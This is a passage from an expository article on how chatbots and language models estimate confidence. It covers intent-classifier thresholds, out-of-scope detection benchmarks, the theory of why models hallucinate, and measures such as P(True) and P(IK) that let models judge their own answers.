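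The exaggeration can also change the answer. Suppose the library adds training questions that make "chewed" 20 times as likely in damage questions as in returns questions. If "bring back a book" counts as one clue, the odds are 20 to 9 in favour of damage, so the damage reply has a 69% chance of being right. Naive Bayes still counts the phrase three times, which gives odds of 729 to 20 in favour of returns. It therefore sends the returns reply with 97% confidence, although that reply has only a 31% chance of being right.

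Rescaling can't fully fix this, because it gives questions with identical scores the same new score. Another question might contain three clues that really are independent, each worth 9 to 1, and also score 99.9%. That score would be correct, but the dog question should score 90%.

### No share for "none of these"

The scores have a further defect when the library has no suitable reply at all. Naive Bayes rests on Bayes' theorem, which for a question $E$ and an intent $C_i$ is:

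$$P(C_i \mid E) = \frac{P(C_i)\,P(E \mid C_i)}{P(E)}$$

Domingos and Pazzani note that the classifier can ignore $P(E)$, since it is the same for every class and can't affect which one wins. That is correct for choosing among known intents. But $P(E)$ is the probability of seeing such a question in the first place, so it is also where a strange question would leave a trace. Suppose the words of some odd message are a thousand times rarer than usual under returns and equally rare under damage. The factor of a thousand cancels, and the two shares come out the same as for an ordinary question. (Keeping $P(E)$ as an alarm is possible but awkward, because every extra word multiplies in another number below 1, and long questions then look strange simply for being long.)

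In the extreme case, a visitor types only "Drills?", a word the program has never seen. The program has no evidence to multiply, so each topic's share is just its proportion of past questions. If 60% of past questions were about returns, returns gets 60%. With a threshold of 50%, the program sends the visitor the returns policy even though it recognised nothing in the message.

A handwritten rule handles this case better. The message contains none of the rule's words, so the rule scores zero and the system sends its fallback reply. This is the best evidence for the view that keyword systems show when they do not understand, and it holds whenever a message on an unfamiliar subject also uses unfamiliar words. It fails when such a message happens to use a rule's words. For example, "Can I bring my dog to the book club in the back room?" contains all three words of the library's returns rule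 and gets the full score of 1.0.

Some help desks avoid intents altogether and treat the question as a search, ranking the prepared replies with a formula such as BM25, long a standard in search engines. BM25 adds up a contribution from every query word that appears in a reply. The contribution depends on how often the word appears there and how rare it is elsewhere, and in one common version the rarity weight is:

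$$\ln\left(1 + \frac{N - n + 0.5}{n + 0.5}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of replies and $n$ the number that contain the word. The scores don't have to add up to a fixed total, so every reply can score low. But they aren't probabilities and have no fixed scale. A word that appears once, in a single reply of average length, adds 4.2 to that reply's score when there are 100 replies and 6.5 when there are 1,000. If the library added 900 replies about opening hours and meeting rooms, the same question would match the same reply with a much higher score. Longer questions also tend to score higher, since each matching word adds to the total. A fallback threshold that used to work may therefore let almost everything through after more replies are added.

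### A test with questions that have no answer

Few people had measured how often this goes wrong, because the usual test sets contained only questions that belonged to some intent. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced a dataset that also included questions outside every intent. Crowd workers wrote 22,500 questions and commands for 150 intents in ten areas such as banking, travel and cooking, with 100 training examples per intent. Another 1,200 were out of scope. Some of these were meant for one of the intents but didn't fit any, and the rest came from prompts on other topics. The researchers kept 1,000 of the 1,200 for the final test.

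Out-of-scope questions are hard to spot when they sound like questions the system supports. For example, "Send a text to mom saying i'm on my way" belongs to a supported intent, but "create a contact labeled mom" doesn't. Earlier work often used out-of-scope examples from a few quite different subjects, which are easier to spot.

Larson and colleagues tried two main ways to detect out-of-scope questions. In the first, they trained the system to treat "out of scope" as a 151st intent, with 100 examples. In the second, they trained it on only the other 150 intents and rejected any question whose top score fell below a threshold. They measured accuracy on in-scope questions and recall on out-of-scope questions, meaning the share the system recognised as out of scope.

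| System | In-scope accuracy, 151st intent | Out-of-scope recall, 151st intent | In-scope accuracy, threshold | Out-of-scope recall, threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 91.0% | 14.5% | 88.2% | 18.0% |
| Dialogflow | 91.7% | 14.0% | 90.8% | 26.7% |
| Rasa | 91.5% | 45.3% | 90.9% | 31.2% |
| MLP | 93.5% | 47.4% | 93.4% | 49.1% |
| BERT | 96.9% | 40.3% | 96.2% | 52.3% |

The SVM (support vector machine) gives a weight to each word and is the closest of these to a plain keyword system. Rasa, like Dialogflow, is a chatbot platform. The MLP and BERT are both neural networks. The MLP is a small one that works on sentence embeddings, and BERT is a larger one pretrained on ordinary text.

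The SVM, Dialogflow and Rasa are almost equally accurate on in-scope questions. But with the 151st intent, Rasa caught 453 of the 1,000 out-of-scope questions, the SVM 145 and Dialogflow 140. Each system gave the rest, about 850 in the SVM's case, replies meant for something else. If 100 of a help desk's 1,000 questions were out of scope, the SVM would mishandle about 85 of them and about 81 of the 900 in-scope questions, so a test without out-of-scope questions would miss more than half of the SVM's errors.

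The 151st intent, "everything else", probably helps the SVM so little because its questions have no distinctive vocabulary in common. Questions about returning books share words, but questions about sports results, contacts and zip codes are alike only in that the system has no reply for them.

The threshold did somewhat better for most systems and worse for Rasa. Its results could also depend heavily on the training data. With only 50 training examples per intent, Rasa's recall under the threshold dropped from 31.2% to 1.0%, and with uneven numbers of examples, both Rasa and the SVM had zero recall. BERT's recall stayed above 52% throughout.

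These recall figures partly reflect how the researchers set the threshold. They chose the value that scored best on a validation set across 151 intents, with "out of scope" counted as just one of them. A threshold that rejected a few more in-scope questions in order to catch many more out-of-scope ones could easily have scored lower. A developer more worried about wrong answers could set it higher. The 18% and 27% figures therefore describe performance at one setting, and the confidence scores may separate the two kinds of question better than those figures suggest.

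### Thresholds in commercial and live systems

Abdellatif and colleagues examined the confidence scores from IBM Watson, Dialogflow, Rasa and Microsoft's LUIS. They used two collections of programmers' questions, one about the history of a software project and one from titles on the help site Stack Overflow. In seven of the eight combinations of platform and collection, correct answers had a higher median confidence than wrong ones. Rasa's scores separated correct answers from wrong ones best, with a median above 0.91 for correct answers on both collections.

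The exception was Dialogflow on the project questions, where the median confidence was 0.73 for correct answers and 1.0 for wrong ones. No threshold can fix this, because even accepting only scores of exactly 1.0 would let through at least half of the wrong answers and reject at least half of the correct ones. The median for wrong answers is based on a few dozen cases at most, since there were 121 test questions and Dialogflow answered most of them correctly. But Abdellatif and colleagues also found forum posts by developers with the same complaint. Some of those developers had started to check Dialogflow's answers with handwritten word patterns, the method used in the oldest keyword systems.

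When the researchers varied the threshold, Rasa's F1 score for picking the right intent stayed steady up to about 0.7 on the project questions, whereas Watson's and Dialogflow's began to fall above 0.3. Lower thresholds generally gave better results, but the test collections favoured them because every question belonged to a known intent. The researchers had discarded 82 Stack Overflow titles with no clear intent, such as "JConsole Web Application". Fallback replies are meant for messages like that one, so a test that leaves such messages out shows little of the benefit of fallbacks and much of their drawback, which is that they replace some correct answers.

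The recruitment chatbots illustrate how a threshold works with real users. According to Kuksenok and Martyniv, the bots answered about 70% of incoming questions without a human. Recruiters confirmed about two thirds of these answers and corrected the rest. Out of every 100 questions, the bots therefore answered roughly 47 correctly and 23 incorrectly, and the other 30 went to a person.

Kuksenok and Martyniv also report evidence in favour of the threshold. They ran a sample of 6,000 recent questions through a general recruitment classifier, and about 40% scored below 0.5 for every topic. Some of these were noise, and many concerned matters specific to one company, such as a particular work-study programme, so low scores tended to mean that the classifier had no suitable category. However, the 23 wrong answers had scores high enough to pass the threshold. The recruiters caught them because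 they were reviewing the bot's work, but the job-seekers had already read the answers by then.

### More examples, or a question back

One remedy is to train on more out-of-scope questions. When Larson and colleagues raised the number from 100 to 250, recall rose from 14.5% to 29.8% for the SVM, from 14.0% to 28.5% for Dialogflow and from 45.3% to 66.0% for Rasa, the best result in the study. In-scope accuracy barely changed. They also tried a separate first stage that only decides whether a question is in scope, and added 14,750 Wikipedia sentences to its out-of-scope examples. Compared with a version that used fewer in-scope questions instead, adding the sentences raised the SVM's recall from 32.2% to 37.7% but lowered the MLP's from 52.8% to 32.4%.

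Good examples of out-of-scope questions take a lot of work to collect, because the collector must know all 150 intents well enough to be sure that a question fits none of them. Only about 69% of the questions that workers wrote in response to out-of-scope prompts were out of scope. The developer also has to guess what unexpected questions people will ask, but can collect such questions from a live system over time.

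Another repair replaces the choice between answering and giving up with a question to the user. den Hengst and colleagues do this with conformal sets, built to include the right intent at a chosen target rate. If the set contains one intent, the chatbot answers. If it contains several, the chatbot asks which one the user meant. With more than seven it asks the user to rephrase, or hands over to a human, since a longer list would be too much to read. (For Dialogflow, which returns only five scores, they lowered the limit to four.)

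| Test questions | Target rate | Answered directly | Average options when asking | Rejected as too ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larson's 150 intents, in scope only | 99% | 97% | 2.7 | 0% |
| Banking questions, using Dialogflow | 90% | 66% | 2.6 | 2% |
| A bank's own Dutch questions | 90% | 25% | 3.5 | 11% |

The share of direct answers counts only the questions that the system didn't reject. On the 150 intents, the chatbot rarely has to ask the user anything. On the bank's own data, about two thirds of all users would get a question back, even though the target was only 90%. The bank's classifier often couldn't narrow a question down to one intent, and users would not have seen this if the system had always sent its top choice.

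The chatbot also has to phrase the clarifying question. The bank's 61 intents can form almost 500 million sets of two to seven intents, far too many for anyone to write a question for each. den Hengst and colleagues mention fixed templates, but they used a generator and did not thoroughly evaluate the quality of its questions. A keyword system that uses such a generator can send text that nobody has checked. A plain "Did you mean A or B?" would avoid that but be less fluent.

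The conformal guarantee doesn't cover out-of-scope questions, so den Hengst and colleagues treat an oversized set of intents as a sign of one, because a strange question should leave the classifier uncertain among many intents. This failed on Larson's data at the normal settings, with an F1 score of 0.07. The AUROC was 0.88, however, so the scores ranked most out-of-scope questions correctly and the cutoff was in the wrong place. After tuning on known out-of-scope examples, F1 rose to 0.91 and AUROC to 0.97. An F1 of 0.91 requires a recall of at least 83%, well above the 66% that Larson and colleagues reached, although the two teams divided the data differently.

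The tuning still needs out-of-scope examples. On Larson's data these came from the same collection as the test questions, and a real help desk won't have such a close match. Den Hengst and colleagues suggest borrowing questions from another subject. In a second test they mixed airline questions into the banking ones and reached an F1 of 0.90, but airline questions are easy to tell from banking questions, and even the untuned method scored 0.76 on that test. The tuned settings also inconvenience people whose questions the system can answer. They work by making the sets larger, so if the chatbot used them in ordinary conversation, it would ask more clarifying questions, with longer lists of options.

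## The view that a generator's probabilities describe text and not truth

A generator's token probabilities estimate what a writer would put next, and on this view they do not describe the world. The argument is based on training, which lowers the generator's average log loss, $-\log \hat p(x)$, where $\hat p(x)$ is the probability the generator gives to a passage $x$ in the training text. This calculation uses only the words of the passage, so learning a widespread false claim lowers the loss just as well as learning a widespread true one.

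Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) described language models as "stochastic parrots", now the best-known phrase for this view, because they combine words by probability without reference to meaning. Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) argued that ChatGPT's output is "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, because it is produced without regard for truth. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) makes the narrower point that a language model captures only what people are likely to write, which differs from what is plausible or possible.

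Kalai and Vempala illustrate the gap between probable text and true text with a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday because the reviews were good. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is predicting well. But if a generator uses the same probabilities to compose such sentences about people at random, nearly all of them will be false.

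### One answer in several wordings

Even when a generator favours the right answer, its probabilities may not show this, because they belong to strings of words. Suppose the library's visitor asks what the chewed book will cost, and the generator gives these probabilities to complete replies:

| Reply | Probability | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| "£10" | 0.30 | No |
| "The price of a new copy" | 0.22 | Yes |
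| "The cost of replacing it" | 0.18 | Yes |
| "Whatever a new copy costs" | 0.12 | Yes |
| "£5" | 0.10 | No |
| "You pay for the replacement" | 0.08 | Yes |

The four correct replies add up to 0.60, so a visitor who gets a randomly drawn reply has a 60% chance of a correct answer, but the most likely single reply is "£10". Treating the probability of the printed string as confidence would give "The price of a new copy" 22%, although the generator gives 60% to replies with that meaning. Longer wordings make this worse because more token probabilities are multiplied together.

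Different wordings of the same answer compete for probability, which Holtzman and colleagues call surface form competition. In one of their examples, GPT-3 has to name the most populous nation in North America and correctly gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". If "USA" is changed to "U.S. of A.", GPT-3 gives "Canada" the higher probability, because people seldom write "U.S. of A." even though it names the same country.

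Their remedy divides out how common the wording is. They score each answer $y$ to a question $x$ by

$$\frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x_{\text{domain}})}$$

where $x_{\text{domain}}$ is a bare lead-in such as "the answer is:", without the question. If "£10" has a probability of 0.20 after a bare lead-in about costs and "The price of a new copy" has 0.01, their scores are 1.5 and 22, and the correct reply wins.

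On the largest GPT-3 model, this change raised accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on a set of school science questions and from 61.0% to 66.7% on a set of common-sense questions. On an easier science set it lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3%, perhaps because many correct answers there were stock phrases. For each of the eight models, the method was best or tied for best on between 62.5% and 87% of the test sets. These results partly support the view, since an answer's raw probability clearly depended on its wording as well as its truth. But they also count against the strongest version of the view, because the method used only the generator's own probabilities, which must therefore have contained information about which answers were right.

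How much of the trouble comes from competing wordings is less clear. Holtzman and colleagues tested this by turning questions around. Instead of asking the model to continue "The bar closed because" with one of two reasons, they put each reason first and measured the probability of the same ending, "the bar closed". Wordings can't compete when there is only one ending to score. In the original order, changing "it was 3 AM" to "it was 3:30AM" lowered the log probability from about −16 to −20, a factor of about 55 if these are natural logarithms. In the reversed order both gave about −12. Holtzman and colleagues conclude that competition is the main reason why raw probabilities do worse than their method. But for the four GPT-3 models, reversing the questions changed the accuracy of raw probabilities by 0, +1.0, −0.2 and −1.6 percentage points, which is hardly the improvement one would expect.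 (The reversed sentences may also be less natural, and this could hide a gain.)

A later reply, *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), shows that competition between wordings can't change the choice, however they are grouped, if the strings outside the answer list have less total probability than the gap between the top two listed answers. If a test lists only "£10" and "The price of a new copy", the gap is 0.08 and the strings outside the list hold 0.48, so competition can change the choice, and here it does. If the two options instead had probabilities of 0.70 and 0.20, competition couldn't change the choice, because the gap of 0.50 would be larger than the 0.10 left for other strings.

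### Why a guess reads like a known fact

A generator learns grammar and facts from the same text, but it gets far more practice at grammar. Nearly every sentence shows how English verbs and dates work, whereas an obituary may be the only page that gives a certain person's birthday. Grammar also has rules that carry over to new sentences, but learning a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help a generator predict another person's.

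In *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo (2026) express this with the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of examples that a family of candidate rules can label in every possible way. Grammar has a compact description and a lower VC dimension, so examples soon rule out the wrong rules. Any person can have any birthday, so the VC dimension grows with the number of people, and a model has to learn each date separately.

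A generator that never learned a person's birthday can still assign a high probability to a correctly formatted date coming next, while spreading that probability across many possible dates. Sampling prints only one of them, so the output doesn't show the alternatives. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since Kalai was born in autumn. Each reply has the same form as a correct answer, so the guessing is apparent only when the three are compared.

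Readers could tell when something was wrong with the output of weaker language models. The trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s predicted each word from the previous two, so they had no basis for predicting "her mind" rather than "his mind" after "completely out of". Kalai and Vempala remark that hallucination wasn't a major problem for these models because they mostly generated gibberish. Fluency has since improved much faster than knowledge of rare facts, so readers can no longer rely on garbled text as a warning sign.

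### A lower bound on false statements

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) turn this reasoning into a theorem in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They compare generating a valid statement with the apparently easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid.

1. Take a finite set of plausible texts and divide it into valid ones, $V$, and errors, $E$. The training text follows a distribution $p$ that contains no errors.
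2. Build an "is it valid" test. Half its items come from $p$, and the other half are errors picked at random from $E$.
3. Use the generator as the judge. It accepts a text $x$ if $\hat p(x)$ is greater than $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of errors, and rejects it otherwise.
4. Call the share of test items that it misjudges $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$, and the probability that the generator produces an error $\text{err}$.

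The theorem then holds for any generator at all:

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The fraction $|V|/|E|$ is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is small for facts like birthdays, which have one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, $\delta = |\hat p(T) - p(T)|$, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between how often the generator produces texts in $T$, the set that the judge accepts, and how often those texts occur in the distribution of training text.

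Suppose a generator produces only statements about the birthdays of 100 people, whom the training distribution mentions equally often. There are 100 true statements and 36,400 false ones (ignoring 29 February). The generator has learned 80 of the birthdays. For the other 20 people, it spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates.

A known birthday has a probability of 0.01, above the threshold of 1/36,400, or 0.0000275. Each guessed date has a probability of 0.01/365, or 0.0000274, just below it. The judge therefore accepts the 80 known birthdays and rejects everything else, including 20 true statements. True statements make up half of the test and the judge rejects a fifth of them, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is 0.10. The generator produces accepted texts exactly as often as they occur in the training distribution, so $\delta$ is 0. The bound is $0.20 - 0.003 = 0.197$. The true error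 rate is 0.199, because a fifth of the generator's statements are about unknown birthdays, and 364 out of 365 of those are wrong.

The factor of 2 comes from two kinds of misjudgement. If the judge accepts an error, the generator produces that error with probability above $1/|E|$, while the test includes it with probability $1/(2|E|)$, at most half as much. If the judge rejects valid texts, the generator must have given them little probability, at most $|V|/|E|$ in total. A calibrated generator still produces rejected texts as often as the training distribution does. Few of the rejected texts it produces are valid, so most must be errors.

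A generator can escape the bound by giving up calibration. Two other generators with the same 80 known birthdays never make an error:

| Generator | Error rate | $\delta$ | Lower bound on errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses the unknown dates | 0.199 | 0 | 0.197 |
| Writes "I don't know" instead | 0 | 0.20 | none |
| Only ever states the 80 known birthdays | 0 | 0.20 | none |

Ordinary training pushes $\delta$ towards zero. If a generator gives 90% of its probability to accepted texts when they make up 80% of the training distribution, slightly scaling down those probabilities lowers the average penalty. Kalai and colleagues show that $\delta$ is the size of the penalty's slope with respect to this scaling factor, so $\delta$ is zero at any minimum where the network is flexible enough to make that adjustment. The two error-free generators in the table describe the training text badly, and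 further ordinary training would turn them into something like the first generator.

### Counting facts that appear once

In practice, nobody has a list of the birthdays a generator failed to learn, so Kalai and Vempala estimated the gap from the training data, using a method from Alan Turing. Suppose 20% of the birthday mentions in the training data are the only mention of that person's birthday. Removing one mention at random then has a 20% chance of leaving no record of that person's birthday. The next new mention is in roughly the same position as the removed one, so it also has about a 20% chance of giving a birthday that isn't in the data.

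Kalai and colleagues extend the result to questions and to training text that includes "I don't know". They call the share of one-off mentions the singleton rate, $\text{sr}$. With $N$ training examples and at least 99% probability,

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta$$

where $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$, or 364 for a birthday. This leads to their headline example: if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts. The one-off facts serve as a measure of how many facts are missing altogether. The bound doesn't depend on the model failing to remember the ones it saw once.

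The correction terms make the guaranteed error rate lower than the headline result suggests. With $\delta = 0$, it is only about 8% for a million examples and 18% for a hundred million. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model can keep its error rate down to about the singleton rate, so no theorem could raise the bound by much.

The bound relies on several assumptions:

- The correct answers are random and independent of one another, so no pattern in the known facts helps with the others.
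- Each fact has only one wording.
- The training examples contain no errors and are independent draws from the same mix of questions that users ask.

Real training text violates all of these assumptions. Kalai and colleagues expect false training text, several wordings per fact and a different mix of questions to raise the error rate further. Patterns in the facts lower the error rate. For example, Kalai and Vempala point out that a model might hallucinate less about what people ate for lunch if many of them eat predictably.

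Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't remove the bound either. A generator trained on that text learns how often people write the phrase, which depends on what the writers knew, not on what the generator has learned.

For facts that appear many times, the bound is close to zero, which fits the observation that models rarely get a country's capital wrong. But facts that appear only once explain only some of the false statements models make. Models have often invented books and articles, even though most real publications are mentioned in several places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this happens because the network stores titles less reliably than a database would. They attribute mistakes in counting letters partly to models processing tokens instead of letters.

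In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) argue that hallucination is inevitable for every model. Their first proof lists all possible models and defines the "truth" so that each model is wrong about at least one input. This shows that no model can be right about everything, but not that a model must make up facts such as birthdays. In a 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues reject the claim of inevitability with the counterexample of a program that has a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

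### A test with films and biographies

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on data in which they controlled how often each fact appeared. They first trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 statements each. Each statement listed a film's actors, title, director, genre and year. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%.

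That is half the slope one would get by ignoring miscalibration. It is consistent with the bound, which subtracts miscalibration, and Miao and Kearns found that miscalibration rose along with the share of one-off facts. But it means that the share of one-off facts is not by itself a forecast of the hallucination rate.

They then deliberately miscalibrated some models. They trained T5-Small, a small neural language model, on invented biographies and repeated 5% of the training examples ten times during the last stage of training. Hallucination fell by about 40%, while accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. But the same late repetition increased hallucination in two GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of today's chatbots. Repeating examples early in training worked better for those models, reducing hallucination by 8–10%.

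The experiment supports the predicted trade-off between calibration and false statements, at least in small models with artificial data. Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper for the journal. The 40% reduction is less useful than it sounds because the researchers measured hallucination in biographies that the model wrote without a prompt, so the model could reduce its errors by writing more often about people it had learned well. A library visitor chooses the subject, so a generator asked about chewed books can't improve its answer by writing about opening hours.

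### Two meanings of "calibrated"

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala use "calibrated" to mean that a model's probabilities agree with the distribution of text. Calibration usually compares a model's confidence with how often it is right, so the title can give the impression that honest confidence causes false statements. If a model is calibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense, the pieces of information it generates with some probability $z$ each make up, on average, a fraction $z$ of naturally occurring text. They define calibration over pieces of information because a fact can be worded in so many ways that calibrated token probabilities are, in their words, "not particularly meaningful".

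The probability that a statement appears in text can be very different from the probability that it is true. Statements of Einstein's birthday make up a minute fraction of all text, so a model calibrated to text should generate one very rarely, even though its confidence that the date is right should be close to 100%. For a common misconception, the probability in text is the higher of the two. If 70% of the pages that answer some question give the same false answer, a model calibrated to text should give that answer a probability of 70%, but its confidence that the answer is correct should be near zero.

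The two kinds of calibration largely coincide for a fixed question when the text is error-free and each answer has only one wording. A generator that gives each possible date of an unknown birthday a probability of 1/365 is calibrated in both senses. This may partly explain why base models often do well on multiple-choice tests, where the answers are single letters. Kalai and Vempala reproduce OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on such a test before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. They note that their theorem concerns a different kind of calibration.

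Kalai and colleagues write that aligned models "should not hallucinate and hence should be poorly calibrated". They mean calibration to the distribution of text. The second generator in the birthday table is poorly calibrated in this sense, with a $\delta$ of 0.20, because it writes "I don't know" for a fifth of its statements and the training distribution never does. Its confidence about correctness can still be perfect, with close to 100% for the 80 known birthdays and 1/365 for any date it might have guessed. So the theorem doesn't justify overconfidence in an assistant. Post-training has to move the model away from the distribution of text, but the theorem doesn't imply that this must make the model's confidence in its answers less accurate.

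### The spread as a sign of doubt

The main reply to this view is that even if a generator's probabilities only describe text, they can separate what it has learned from what it is guessing, as they do in the birthday example. The generator that guesses is wrong about a fifth of the time, but the judge, which uses only the generator's probabilities, rejects all 36,400 false statements. It also rejects 20 true ones, which are birthdays the generator never learned. When asked for a single birthday, the generator puts nearly all the probability on one date if it knows the birthday and 1/365 on each date if it doesn't. Kalai and Vempala cite work showing that models' probabilities and answers to follow-up questions can reveal hallucinations, and they consider this consistent with their theorem.

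Someone who can't see a model's probabilities can sample its answer more than once, as with the three dates from DeepSeek-V3. Kalai and colleagues tried a simple version of this on 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered each question twice, then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained.

| Model | Wrong, without check | Wrong, with check | Correct, without check | Correct, with check |
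|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28% | 9% | 71% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 14% | 49% | 42% |
| Grok 4 | 47% | 15% | 49% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% | 20% | 37% | 34% |

For three of the four models, the check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers and between a seventh and a quarter of the correct ones. This difference shows that the spread is related to correctness. The remaining errors, on 9% to 20% of the questions, occurred when the model judged two answers consistent but the first was wrong. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the paper's rounded scores and may be off by a percentage point. More refined methods, such as semantic entropy, take more samples and measure the spread across different meanings.

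Supporters of the view can accept these figures and still maintain that the probabilities describe text. A spread of probability over several dates shows that the training text didn't clearly favor one, and in well-documented subjects this happens to coincide with lacking the correct answer. Their point about the reader also holds, because a single printed reply doesn't show the spread.

Another possible reply is that some models have no such signal. In *Resisting Correction*, Cataneo (2026) compared a token-probability measure with correctness on school mathematics problems for the base version of Llama-3.2-3B, a model with about 3 billion parameters. Across 2,000 samples, the correlation was 0.035, with a p-value of 0.114, meaning that a correlation at least this far from zero would occur about 11% of the time if there were no true correlation. Cataneo concludes that token probabilities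 in models of this size contain no useful signal.

For this model and this measure, the result is fairly strong evidence against a useful linear relationship. With 2,000 independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.01 to 0.08. But the samples may not be independent, because Cataneo describes the dataset as 500 problems, and the 2,000 samples could be those problems under four different prompts. With only 500 independent cases, the interval would extend to about 0.12, which is still a weak correlation.

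The conclusion about models of this size goes too far, because Cataneo tested only one small model with one measure, the probability of the top token. Mathematics is also an awkward test for that measure because a solution takes many steps. After an early mistake, the model can give high probability to every later token because each follows from the wrong number, much as "£10" followed from "a damage fee of". A birthday, by contrast, depends on one or two tokens, and a model that hasn't learned the date has to spread its probability among the alternatives at those tokens. Cataneo asked no questions of that kind and did not compare repeated answers.

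## The view that a generator holds a usable signal of its own errors

Supporters of this view argue that the right method can detect a generator's uncertainty even when a single reply doesn't show it. They reason that the network's internal state differs between an answer it has learned and a guess. The two-answer check that Kalai and colleagues ran on GPT-5 and other recent models is a crude version of such a method. Other methods ask the model to judge its own answer, measure how much many sampled answers vary, or read the activations directly.

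### A verdict on the model's own answer

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested four Anthropic base models with between 800 million and 52 billion parameters. They began with multiple-choice questions with lettered options, so that each answer was a single token, such as "(A)", and probability was not split among different wordings of the same answer. The largest models' probabilities for the letters matched well with how often each option was right. Calibration improved with model size in almost every case, and also when the prompt included a few solved examples.

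A model can do well on this test by comparing the listed options. Kadavath and colleagues tested whether it could reject all of them by replacing the last option with "none of the above". Accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, fell sharply, and the 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option too rarely. Showing it 20 solved examples didn't help. Intent classifiers similarly struggle to reject out-of-scope queries.

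The researchers had more success when they asked about one answer at a time:

1. Sample an answer from the model, such as "James Monroe" for the third president of the United States.
2. Write a new prompt that contains the question, this answer and two options, "(A) True" and "(B) False".
3. Read the probability that the model gives to "(A)". Kadavath and colleagues call this P(True).

P(True) is still a token probability, so it measures how likely a piece of text is. But the token is a judgment of whether the answer is correct, so the score depends less on how common the answer's wording is.

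When the proposed answers came from existing tests, the largest model was well calibrated except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. Its own answers were harder to judge. Without solved examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%, perhaps because a model's wrong samples are answers to which it already assigns a fairly high probability. Samples from smaller models were easier to judge for models of every size.

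Two changes to the prompt helped. Adding solved examples improved calibration more than discrimination. Showing the model five of its own samples before asking whether one of them was correct improved its verdicts on short answers, but helped less with computer code and worked mathematics. With these changes, answers with a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be right than the model's answers in general, and the difference grew with model size. However, the 20 solved examples came from the same test as the questions, and a library visitor's question doesn't come with a matching set of graded examples.

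Kadavath and colleagues also briefly tested models post-trained with human ratings. These looked badly miscalibrated, but a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected the problem on three tests. They warn that more intensive post-training might distort the probabilities in ways that changing the temperature could not fix.

### Predicting success before the answer

A second measure from the same study, P(IK), estimates the chance that "I know" the answer before the model has written one. It requires extra training:

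1. Sample 30 answers to each of many trivia questions and grade them.
2. If 20 answers to a question are right and 10 are wrong, add 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" to the training data and 10 labelled "I don't know".
3. Give the network an additional output and train the whole model so that this output predicts the label from the question.
4. For a new question, read this output at the last token of the prompt.

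On new trivia questions, P(IK) from the largest model was very well calibrated. The model's P(IK) was 18% when it was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. This rose to 78% when the prompt also contained a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame, even though the model had been trained only on questions without articles. Hints for mathematics problems had a similar effect. Good hints raised P(IK) the most, misleading hints raised it less, and hints taken from other problems lowered it.

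Results were weaker on unfamiliar tasks. Kadavath and colleagues compared a model trained only on trivia with one trained on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and Python programming. Neither had trained on school mathematics.

| Test questions | AUROC, trivia training | AUROC, four-task training | Brier score, trivia training | Brier score, four-task training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
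| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python programming | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| School mathematics | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The arithmetic row separates discrimination from calibration. After training on trivia alone, P(IK) already ranked the arithmetic questions very well, but the values themselves were far off, and training on arithmetic cut the Brier score from 0.194 to 0.042. On story completion, the trivia-trained version gave low values to nearly everything. Its Brier score of 0.431 is much worse than the 0.25 that a constant confidence of 50% would get. (The Brier scores for school mathematics look better than they should, because the model got most of those problems wrong and a low P(IK) was usually a safe prediction.)

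P(IK) might also estimate how hard a question is for any model. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues trained two 12-billion-parameter models on different text and selected the trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. Model A's average P(IK) was 46% on the questions that only A got right and 41% on those that only B got right. Model B's averages were 48% on its own questions and 41% on A's. Each model's P(IK) therefore contains some information specific to that model, but the difference is only five to seven points. Much of the remaining signal probably reflects general difficulty, which would still help someone who only wants a warning about hard questions.

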